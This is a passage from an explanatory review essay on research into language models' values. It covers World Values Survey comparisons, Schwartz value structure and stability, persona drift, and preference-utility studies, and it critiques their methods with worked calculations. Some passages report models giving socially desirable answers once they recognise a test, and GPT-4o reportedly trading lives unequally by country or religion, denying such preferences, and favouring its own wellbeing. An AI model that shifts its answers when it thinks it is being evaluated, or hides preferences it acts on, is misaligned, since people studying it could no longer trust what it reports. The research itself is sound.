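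In the biggest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Keqing Zhang and colleagues put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, 23 of them closed-source and 83 open-source. They compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 people who took the survey between 2017 and 2022. Each question came with 625 background situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank.

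For each question, the researchers averaged over the answers a model might give:

$$\bar{s}_q = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, s(a)$$

Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $s(a)$ is the number from 0 to 1 assigned to that answer. On the question of how important friends are, "very important" counts as 1 and "rather important" as 0.66, so a model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% scores about 0.90. The researchers then combined the questions into ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's values.

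They report that the models cluster at or beyond the edge of the human range. In this ten-dimensional space, the average distance from the human mean was 0.527 for people, 0.984 for the closed-source models that the researchers list, and 0.752 for the open-source models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest, at 1.505. On a related measure that also accounts for the spread of answers, no two countries were more than 0.484 apart, but most models were further than that from every country.

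The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Most of the closed-source models came closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers call this pattern "value crystallization" and conclude that models have a value system of their own.

Some models don't fit this description. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is about as far from the human mean as people are on average, and two small Hunyuan models are closer. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) are nearer to the mean than the rarest human type (0.691).

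### Can survey answers become Schwartz scores?

The weakest part of the study is the conversion into ten values. The World Values Survey wasn't written to measure them, so the researchers had five language models decide which values each question bears on and took the majority answer. As an example of high confidence, they cite the question about friends, which all five models assigned to stimulation and conformity. The obvious choice would be benevolence, which is about the welfare of people one is close to. Models that learned from much the same text can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

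After conversion, the average person's top three values are universalism, power and conformity. But when Schwartz and Bardi compared samples from more than fifty countries, benevolence usually came first and power was near the bottom. The converted "power" score most likely measures something other than what Schwartz meant by power, though people could also have changed.

Some scores may also rest on only a couple of questions. In the researchers' tables for two small models, every figure for stimulation is a multiple of one eighth, and every figure for power is close to a multiple of one sixth. Averaging two questions with five answer options each would give steps of one eighth, and two questions with four options each would give steps of one sixth. This matters because stimulation is the top value for nine of the twelve closed-source models they list, while benevolence is in the top three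 for only one.

The researchers don't describe any centring either. One of their five human types, about a quarter of all respondents, scores low on all ten values, which may partly reflect how those people use answer scales. The type closest to the models scores high on several values at once, so the models' position could also partly reflect how they use the scales.

Another claim is that models vary less than people do. About half of the 21 representative models showed less variation than any national population. But this compares thousands of different people in each country with one model answering under different backgrounds. One person who filled in the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than a national population.

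### Emojis and missing queries

Before they get to the survey, the researchers argue that models are unstable on subjective matters. Their evidence is the emoji task from the previous section. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times which emoji went with each tweet, at a temperature of 0.2, and the answers varied on more than half of the tweets. The same models were consistent on mathematical problems.

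This is poor evidence about values. A tweet about a wedding could plausibly end with any of several hearts, and a model that finds two of them about equally likely will switch between them. At temperature $T$, the program in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$P_T(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives one emoji a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, these become about 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 0.2. Five draws will then include both emojis about 79% of the time. With starting probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, both appear only about 7% of the time. So the inconsistency shows that the model gave different emojis similar probabilities for many of the tweets, which is unrelated to the model's own preferences because the task was to predict someone else's emoji. Repeating the survey questions would have been a better test.

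The number of queries is also unclear. The abstract gives 150,000 per model, which fits 242 questions asked in each of 625 situations. That comes to 15.9 million for 106 models, but the methods section gives a total of about 31.8 million, twice as many. The researchers compare direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, so they may have asked everything twice, but they don't say so. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the results, but anyone repeating the study would need to know which total is correct.

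### Further out than Sweden

In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models and placed them on Inglehart's cultural map. It used questions that distinguish people from one another especially well, according to a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Using these questions avoids the conversion problem, since the map was designed for them.

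*I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an article about the test in the Italian newspaper Il Post, reports that all the models but one fell in the self-expression half of the map. These models were often more secular and more concerned with civil rights and the environment than the average person in any country surveyed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were even further out than Sweden. The exception, Talkie, was trained only on texts published before 1931. It gave more conservative answers but was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

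Talkie's answers suggest that training text accounts for much of how a model responds. The developer's country seems to matter less. Chinese models avoid or limit their answers on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, but Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that many of them still sound progressive on same-sex marriage and gun control. Tunguz (2026) points out that DeepSeek R1 is almost in the same place on the map as GPT-4o but far from the later DeepSeek V4 Flash.

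One possible explanation for why a model trained on human writing ends up further out than every country is that a country's score is an average over people who disagree, while a model may give the same answer every time. For example, the survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose 70% of Swedes strongly disagree, which counts as 1, and 30% just disagree, which counts as 0.75. Sweden's average is then 0.925. A model that always strongly disagrees scores 1, so it is further out than Sweden even though it gave the most common Swedish answer.

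The same arithmetic could explain part of the distance in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. It would also fit with an earlier result that seems to conflict with both studies. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) describes research by a Harvard team, including the psychologist Mohammad Atari, that found models' answers to the survey were closest to those of Western societies. Models' answers can be outside the range of national averages and still be closer to Sweden's than to any other country's.

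Some of the questions usually used for the map, such as how happy the respondent is and whether she has signed a petition, also make little sense for a chatbot. A model has never signed a petition, so its answer can only be a guess about the sort of respondent it is supposed to be.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | Models | What scored high | What scored low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | 4 | Universalism, self-direction | Achievement, power, security |
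| Han and colleagues | 44 | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Tradition, power, achievement |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | 106 | Stimulation, for most of the closed-source models listed | Not listed |
| *The Economist*, as reported by Il Post | 25 | Secular and self-expression values | Traditional and survival values |

In both studies that use Schwartz's portraits, models rate self-direction high and power and achievement low. The evidence is less consistent for universalism and benevolence, since universalism stands out in one study and benevolence in the other. The cultural map measures neither directly, although concern for civil rights and the environment is close to universalism.

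The two studies appear to contradict each other on security because they measured different things. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared how much models and people care about security, while Han and colleagues compared how much models care about security and other values. A model could rank security third among its own values and still score below most people on it. This difference may also explain why benevolence isn't on Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' list. People already tend to put benevolence first, so a model that does the same won't stand out.

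The stimulation result doesn't fit the others. I would be surprised if a better way of scoring the answers gave the same result, because the conversion also makes power the second most important value in the world.

### Why a model might score high on benevolence

If a model rates every benevolence item near the top of the scale, it may favour kindness in general. It may also be giving the answer that sounds best or responding to the layout of the question.

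Researchers can test for layout effects by reversing the answer scale. Averaging over both versions cancels a model's tendency to favour one position, as with the order of the student's two job offers. Han and colleagues did this with six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse.

Centring would remove the habit if it were equally strong for every item, but a model probably relies on position most when it has no leaning. For example, a model might firmly endorse kindness in either order but have no view on power, and so pick whichever option comes first. It would then reject power when "not like me at all" comes first and endorse it when the scale is reversed. A researcher who used only the first order would report that the model dislikes power.

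The order of the answer options can greatly affect which one a model picks. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The models tended to favour particular positions and labels, such as the answer marked "A". When the researchers randomised the order, the models chose each option about equally often. However, that survey asks about facts such as the respondent's household and job, and a model has neither, so it had little basis for preferring one answer. Value questions can produce more stable answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models' forced choices mostly stayed the same when the order changed, but in Jung and colleagues' tests of sexism and morality, the answers often changed.

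A model that picks options at random can also look human, because its scores land near the middle of every scale. That may be closer to the average person's scores than a model with firm opinions would get. This could be one reason why, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, some small open-source models came closest to the human mean. The researchers warn against treating those models as more human.

Reversing the scale doesn't prevent socially desirable answers, because a model that favours kind-sounding answers can choose "very much like me" wherever it appears. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models a Big Five personality test and varied how many questions they saw at once. With more questions in view, the models could identify it as a personality test, and their answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's answers moved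 by 1.2 human standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average person and someone who scores higher than 88% of people. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so a tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain it.

Salecha and colleagues studied personality traits, but values questionnaires seem just as exposed to the same bias. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues submitted all 57 items together, which makes it easy to recognise a test, and they asked in their instruction what the developer wanted, which is close to asking for the desirable answer. The profile they found may therefore partly reflect how a good chatbot is supposed to sound.

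It is harder to tell what the items in *Value Portrait* measure. For example, only the human ratings connect a reply to a letter about a difficult mother-in-law with benevolence. Models still scored high on benevolence, which counts against their merely recognising a famous questionnaire. It doesn't rule out a preference for whatever sounds nice, since a model can identify a reply as kind without identifying what the test measures.

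When people give a socially desirable answer, they hide their other priorities. A man who says he cares about the poor to impress an interviewer will act on them when the interviewer leaves. A model may have no other priorities to hide. If its training rewarded answers that people approve of, the agreeable answer and the model's ordinary tendency could be the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers would need a situation in which the model has no sign that anyone is testing it and the kind option means giving up something else it was trained to provide.

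## Do a model's stated values hold together across contexts?

A questionnaire can produce a neat profile of a model's values even if the model's answers are inconsistent. Researchers test *structure* by checking whether a model's values relate to each other as they do in people, for example whether higher scores for stimulation come with lower scores for conformity. They test *stability* by checking whether the model ranks its values in the same order after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded question or a conversation about chess.

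A model could pass either test and fail the other. If it always ranked power and universalism joint first, its ranking would be stable, but few people would share it. If it answered like a monk in one conversation and like a stockbroker in the next, each set of answers might make sense on its own, but we couldn't predict how it would answer in a third conversation.

### Looking for the circle in a model

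In Schwartz's circle of human values, people who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, looked for this structure in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each model all 57 portraits from Schwartz's revised questionnaire at once, and repeated this 300 times for each of five prompts, at two temperatures.

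The basic prompt only asked the model how much it resembled each person described. The other prompts also told it to answer as a particular person. One gave a title and surname, another gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, and a third gave a short character sketch that the model had written. The last, which the researchers call *value anchoring*, described the person by only one of Schwartz's nineteen values. For example, one version told the model to answer as a person that is "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

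For each prompt, the researchers calculated how the nineteen values correlated over the 300 runs and turned the correlations into a map by multidimensional scaling. They lined this map up with one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match would score 0. Nineteen points scattered at random would score about 0.92 on average, according to a rough calculation that assumes the maps are scaled to the same size, as is usual.

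| Prompt | Distance from the human map (range over models and temperatures) |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Character written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4's map was about as far from the human one as a random scatter. Value anchoring cut the distance from around 0.9 to a little over 0.2, and gave the best or joint-best match for every model except Gemma 2 27B, which matched slightly better with demographic details (0.15 against 0.17).

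### Does the circle belong to the model or to the prompt?

Anchoring works because the models score the eighteen values that the prompt leaves out consistently with the anchored one. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value got the highest score, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and the scores kept falling towards the opposite side. In five of the six models, the pattern resembled a sine wave.

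That pattern is enough to produce a circle. Suppose value $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$, and its score when value $k$ is the anchor is $\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k)$. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values over all the anchors is

$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Neighbours are about 19 degrees apart, so their correlation is 0.95, while values on opposite sides have a correlation close to −1.

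The prompt doesn't contain any of this. An instruction about protecting the environment includes nothing about power, so the model must have learned in training that someone who values the environment probably cares little about power. But it may have learned this as a fact about people. Schwartz's circle is well known in psychology, and the training text probably includes descriptions of it as well as millions of people talking about what matters to them.

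The absence of the human circle in the basic prompt's results also doesn't show that the model's values conflict. The circle describes differences between people. If one woman filled in the questionnaire 300 times, her scores would barely change, and the correlations between them would mostly reflect mistakes and changes in mood. The basic prompt similarly collects repeated answers from one model, and Rozen and colleagues report that those answers varied very little.

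Other results with the basic prompt are harder to excuse. The models gave inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value, which would be a fault even in one person's answers. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first and caring for those close to it eighteenth, while people rank them sixteenth and first.

I think the circle reflects the model's knowledge of how people's values fit together, while the priorities come from the prompt. The Gemma models complicate this a little, because they came close to the circle with only a name or a few demographic details, so a model doesn't always need to be told a value. The average ranking under anchoring also correlated with the human one at 0.75 to 0.85. Every value took a turn as the anchor, so their effects should roughly cancel out, presumably leaving the model's estimate of what people in general care about.

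### Sorting 140 statements

In a *Q-sort*, people arrange statements in columns from most to least important, and each column has a fixed number of places. Like Rokeach's rankings, this stops people from calling everything important. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and twelve models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, with only eight places in the top column. The models came from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model ranked all the statements, and a program then divided the ranking into columns. Each model repeated the task ten times at each of two temperatures.

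The people's answers formed three broad viewpoints, which the researchers called "empathic protection" (the most common), "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". The models' average rankings correlated only weakly with even the closest viewpoint, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. This looks much worse than the match under value anchoring, but ranking 140 statements at once is harder than rating 57 portraits, and grouping the portraits into nineteen values removes some of the noise.

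The main analysis compared a human map of how the statements relate to each other with each model's map. No model scored above 0.38 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. This comparison has a serious weakness, because the human map shows how different people disagree, while each model's map shows how ten runs of the same model differ. There is no reason to expect those runs to vary the way people do.

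The method also fails when a model is perfectly consistent. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking in every run, even at a temperature of 0.7, so the researchers couldn't draw a map for them. This consistency may not reflect firm values, since a small model might return the statements in the order it received them.

A smaller check tells us more about stability. The researchers reworded the instruction for GPT-5.1 and ran each version three times. Two runs with the same wording had a correlation of about 0.48. If the wording made no difference, averages of three runs should therefore correlate at about

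$$\frac{3 \times 0.48}{1 + 2 \times 0.48} \approx 0.73$$

The correlations between wordings were 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, so rewording the instruction changed the ranking far more than chance did.

### A chat about chess

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether an irrelevant conversation changes a model's values. They had each of 21 models chat with a copy of itself, which played the user, about chess, grammar, history, a joke or a poem. After a few messages, they gave the model Schwartz's portraits. In some runs, they also told the model to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real-world personas.

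With characters, they measured *rank-order stability*, the degree to which respondents keep their relative positions on a value when the situation changes. Suppose four characters get these scores for benevolence:

| Character | After a joke | After chess |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5.5 (1st) | 4.3 (3rd) |
| Frodo | 5.2 (2nd) | 5.0 (1st) |
| Gimli | 4.1 (3rd) | 4.6 (2nd) |
| Sauron | 1.3 (4th) | 1.8 (4th) |

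If $d$ is how many places a character moves and $n$ is the number of characters, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(2^2+1^2+1^2+0^2)}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

If the chess conversation had instead lowered every character's score by one point, the characters' ranking would have stayed the same and the stability would have been 1, the maximum.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, scored highest with the Tolkien characters, at 0.43 averaged over the ten values. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20. With the real-world personas, Mixtral reached 0.50. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite studies of people that found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. So the order of the characters changed more over a short chat than the order of real people did over eight years of early adulthood.

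The models' stated values were more stable when they weren't playing a character. Here the researchers measured *ipsative stability*, which compares the order of one respondent's values across situations. Mixtral scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 0.47 in its chat version and 0.17 before chat training. People scored 0.66 and 0.59 over the same years, which gave them time to change, so the comparison favours the models.

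An earlier section split a score into a lasting average for each value, a shift caused by the context, and random variation. If $\sigma_m^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of these three parts, and the shifts in different contexts are independent, the expected correlation between two contexts is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Very roughly, then, lasting differences between values account for 84% of the variation in Mixtral's scores, but only 17% in the untuned Llama's.

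The researchers also tested longer conversations, using only Mixtral with Tolkien characters. As the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while ipsative stability stayed high. The characters drifted towards the same priorities, so the values expressed by Gandalf and Sauron became more alike.

The model seems to have returned to a default order of values even though it was still instructed to play a character. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a varied population, but it's some evidence that the model has values of its own. The result comes from only one older model, however, and newer ones may be better at staying in character.

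### Paraphrases, translations and reversed scales

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write and translate about 8,000 questions on topics ranging from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They then tested whether models answered consistently across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, and versions of the same question in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They also tested whether models took the same side in multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

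The researchers' inconsistency score runs from 0 to about 0.46, the score for a complete reversal on a yes-or-no question. On related questions, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19, while the 84 people who took the same test averaged 0.29. Another 81 people took a test with paraphrased questions. The larger models, including GPT-4o, were at least as consistent as people on both tests. They were also relatively consistent across languages, though the researchers had no human comparison for that.

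The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Their consistency also varied from topic to topic, as people's did. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia but 0 on women's rights. Some of this variation is reasonable, since you can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalizing it.

The version of Llama 3 without post-training was even more consistent on related questions, averaging 0.12. It may not have had firmer opinions, though, because a model that gave "yes" a 50% probability on every question would score a perfect 0.

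Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. On a question with four options, the average would shift by about that much if a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction.

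They also tested the models as recruiters. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models said which letters they preferred. Asking the models for reasons first had the largest effect, shifting the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect larger than 0.09.

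Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also affected the results for some values. Khan and colleagues treat the change of role as trivial, which seems doubtful, because an applicant might like a bold letter that a hiring manager finds alarming.

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o's preferences between saving lives in different countries, which Mazeika and colleagues had studied by forcing the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that every time. They conclude that the apparent bias depends on the format of the question. But GPT-4o may still have a weak bias that affects its answers when it has to choose.

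### Why do the conclusions differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as a change. Suppose a new layout lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities, so they would record almost no change. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and recorded the answer, so they would see "yes" become "no".

Moore and colleagues also had to treat each person's answer as completely certain, because people's answers don't come with probabilities. A nearly undecided person who changed her answer therefore got the full penalty for inconsistency, while a nearly undecided model that changed its answer got hardly any. This makes the models look more consistent than they should when compared with people.

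The standards of comparison also differ. Countries' averages are so close together that changing a few answers can easily shift a model's score by more than the gap between them. That matters a lot for a claim that a model's values are closer to Germany's than to Japan's, but less for whether the model consistently ranks kindness above power.

The type of change probably matters too. Moore and colleagues changed the wording and language of their questions, while Khan and colleagues mostly changed the layout or the task. Jung and colleagues had also found that reversing the answer scale changed far more answers than changing the punctuation did. But wording can still matter, since changing it altered GPT-5.1's ranking of 140 statements.

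The studies also seem to disagree about whether a prompt can give a model a value. Moore and colleagues added the names of values to Schwartz's portraits and found that a relevant name usually affected the answer less than unrelated names did. Value anchoring worked much better, perhaps because it describes a person in ordinary words instead of using technical terms like "universalism".

People's answers also shift. The Israeli students' scores on Schwartz's portraits correlated at 0.66 to 0.88 over two weeks. That is a better benchmark for a chatbot than people's stability over eight years of growing up, and none of the 21 models reached the bottom of this range while playing characters. But psychologists don't normally have people chat about chess between the two tests or reverse the scale for the second, so nobody knows exactly how a person would do on the models' tests.

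### Short answers and long ones

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get several paragraphs rather than a rating from 1 to 6. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares the values in short and long answers from small Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models, before and after post-training.

For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public. The values on one side include honesty and courage, and those on the other include privacy and independence.

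The researchers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in online team games. Each value is a player and each action has a team of values, whose strength is the sum of its players' strengths:

$$\eta(A) = \sum_{a \in A} p_a$$

Every value starts with a rating of 25. When a model chooses between two actions, the ratings of the values linked to the chosen action rise and those linked to the other fall. In one Qwen model, respect ended at 32.3 and avoiding conflict at 20.3. Unlike Chen and colleagues' labels, this method lets an action involve several values.

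For the long answers, the researchers asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the ones that best reflected the model's own values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though post-training modestly strengthened the correlation. The long answers didn't always agree with each other either. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ranking from 5.

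Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the 301 values included near-synonyms that GPT-4o could easily confuse, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not be good at ordering arguments by their own priorities. A good opening argument can also be the easiest one to explain. Moore and colleagues found that larger models were only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, but they compared the side each answer took, which is much easier to keep constant than the order of 301 values.

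### Agents that argue with each other

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether models keep values that researchers assign to them. They created 1,238 agents based on people who had taken the World Values Survey. Each agent had its respondent's background, a position on Inglehart's two dimensions, and a randomly assigned style of arguing. The agents then held almost 3,900 conversations about topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept summaries of what had happened.

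Another model judged which values the agents expressed. On the stricter of two tests, only 44% of the agents run by GPT-4o expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The figure was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model. Very few agents drifted after that (2% for GPT-4o, 4% for Gemini and 6% for Gemma).

In a smaller trial with 82 agents, the researchers removed the demographic details and kept the assigned values. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71% and Gemini's to 68%, but Gemma's reached only 39%. A description of an elderly Catholic farmer may bring in assumptions about farmers and Catholics that conflict with the assigned values. Agents told to be persuasive were also much more likely to express the wrong values, perhaps because they used whichever arguments sounded most convincing.

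The low rate of drift is weaker evidence of stable values than it seems. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its complete history, which included those two. The agents averaged about six conversations each, so this overlap made a large measured change less likely. The agents could also consult their summaries, so an agent might have stayed consistent by repeating the beliefs recorded in them. Mixtral had no such summaries in the experiment with Tolkien characters, and the differences between the characters faded as the conversations grew longer.

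The choice of topics may also have skewed the results. Many agents that started in the middle of the dimension from survival to self-expression ended up near the survival end, which Inglehart associates with economic and physical security. But most of the fifteen topics were about work, pay or benefits, and an agent that discusses unemployment benefits for long is likely to sound worried about economic security. The judge may therefore have mistaken the subject of a conversation for the agents' values, which would also make the agents look worse at expressing their assigned values from the start.

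## Do models have consistent preferences over outcomes?

A value can be a preference for a way of acting or for an outcome. Researchers can study preferences for outcomes by asking a model what it would like to happen. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, had models choose between pairs of them, and tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. A single ranking mostly could for the larger models, and the researchers concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

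There is good evidence that these choices are consistent, and newer models give similar results. It is much less clear that consistent choices amount to a value system. The most alarming findings, about how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another, are the least reliable.

### From choices to numbers

The outcomes include "you" receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only a letter as the answer. They asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the 20 answers, so that a habit of picking one letter would cancel out.

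Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. To save money, a program selected about 9,000 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in rank or had rarely come up. The researchers then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which assumes that an outcome's appeal varies a little each time someone considers it. Each outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, we first divide the gap between their means by the combined spread:

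$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a pet parrot has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The bottom of the fraction is $\sqrt{0.5+0.5} = 1$, and the probability of choosing the parrot is $\Phi(1)$, or about 0.84, so the model should pick the parrot in about 17 of its 20 answers. If both variances were 2, the same difference in means would give a probability of about 0.69.

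The researchers fit the model by adjusting 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. They then check its predictions on pairs they had left out of the fitting.

### Cycles and a single ranking

A single ranking is possible only if the choices are transitive, so that they never run in a circle. Suppose a model prefers the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to the mug, and the mug to the parrot. A utility function that fitted all three choices would need

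$$u(\text{parrot}) > u(\text{kayak}) > u(\text{mug}) > u(\text{parrot})$$

so the parrot's utility would have to be greater than itself. No choice of numbers can achieve that. The Thurstonian model can't produce such a cycle either, because it gives an outcome more than a 50% chance only when that outcome has the higher mean.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. They report that cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, and that they made up less than 1% of sampled triads for the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in about a quarter of triads. They give GPT-4o's figure as a logarithm, −1.61, without stating the base. If the base is 10, about 2.5% of its triads were cycles.

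The fit improved too. GPT-4o's utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs not used to fit them, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Common sense, such as that \$500,000 is more than \$10 and that asteroid strikes are bad, is enough to rank many of the pairs consistently. A weak model may produce cycles because it misreads questions, not because its priorities conflict. The more capable models' utilities also resembled each other more closely, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. We would expect this if the models were all learning what people generally think of these outcomes.

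A good fit to a ranking doesn't show that the ranking is a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collects pairwise choices about the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms, as well as about jokes and moral dilemmas. A model that knew the cities' populations would rank them without cycles, but ranking Chicago above Boise wouldn't mean that it valued Chicago more.

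That paper also argues, as its title says, that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one. Cycles can arise from a mixture of rankings that are each perfectly coherent. Suppose a model uses one of these three at random each time it answers:

- parrot, kayak, mug
- kayak, mug, parrot
- mug, parrot, kayak

The parrot then beats the kayak, the kayak beats the mug, and the mug beats the parrot, each two times out of three. A model with several values might well answer this way, attending to fun in one answer and usefulness in the next, but so might a model that interprets the question differently each time.

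The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.6% against 93.4%), so a model evidently no longer has to be huge to make consistent choices. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because the outcomes differed from the original 500.

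### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Utilities also make it possible to compare quantities of different things. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare outcomes that involved various numbers of lives in various countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $b_X$ is the utility of one life in country $X$, and $a_X$ measures how quickly utility rises with the number. The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is

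$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right)$$

In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would exchange about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. GPT-4o may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

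The formula can produce rates this extreme even from a slight bias. Suppose the gap between $b_{\text{Japan}}$ and $b_{\text{US}}$ is 0.23 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5. If equal numbers of people are at stake, the model will favour the Japanese only 59% of the time. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is $e^{0.23}$, or about 1.3. With a slope of 0.1, it is $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. So a model with this slight bias will appear to value Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones if it hardly reacts to the number of lives. Its main fault would be treating saving ten people as barely better than saving one, which is also worrying but unrelated to nationality.

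The researchers defend the curves by pointing out that they fit closely, and they excluded any entity whose mean squared error was above 0.05. But a mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.22, which is almost as large as the gap in this example. Readers need the slopes as well as the exchange rates to tell a strong bias from a weak one.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and call this selfish. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use to compare treatments. One such year is a year of life in full health, and it isn't obvious what that would mean for a chatbot. GPT-4o might have answered as though it were a person. Other questions in the study encourage this by offering "you" a horse, a New York apartment or a job as a fry cook.

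### What if the model doesn't mind?

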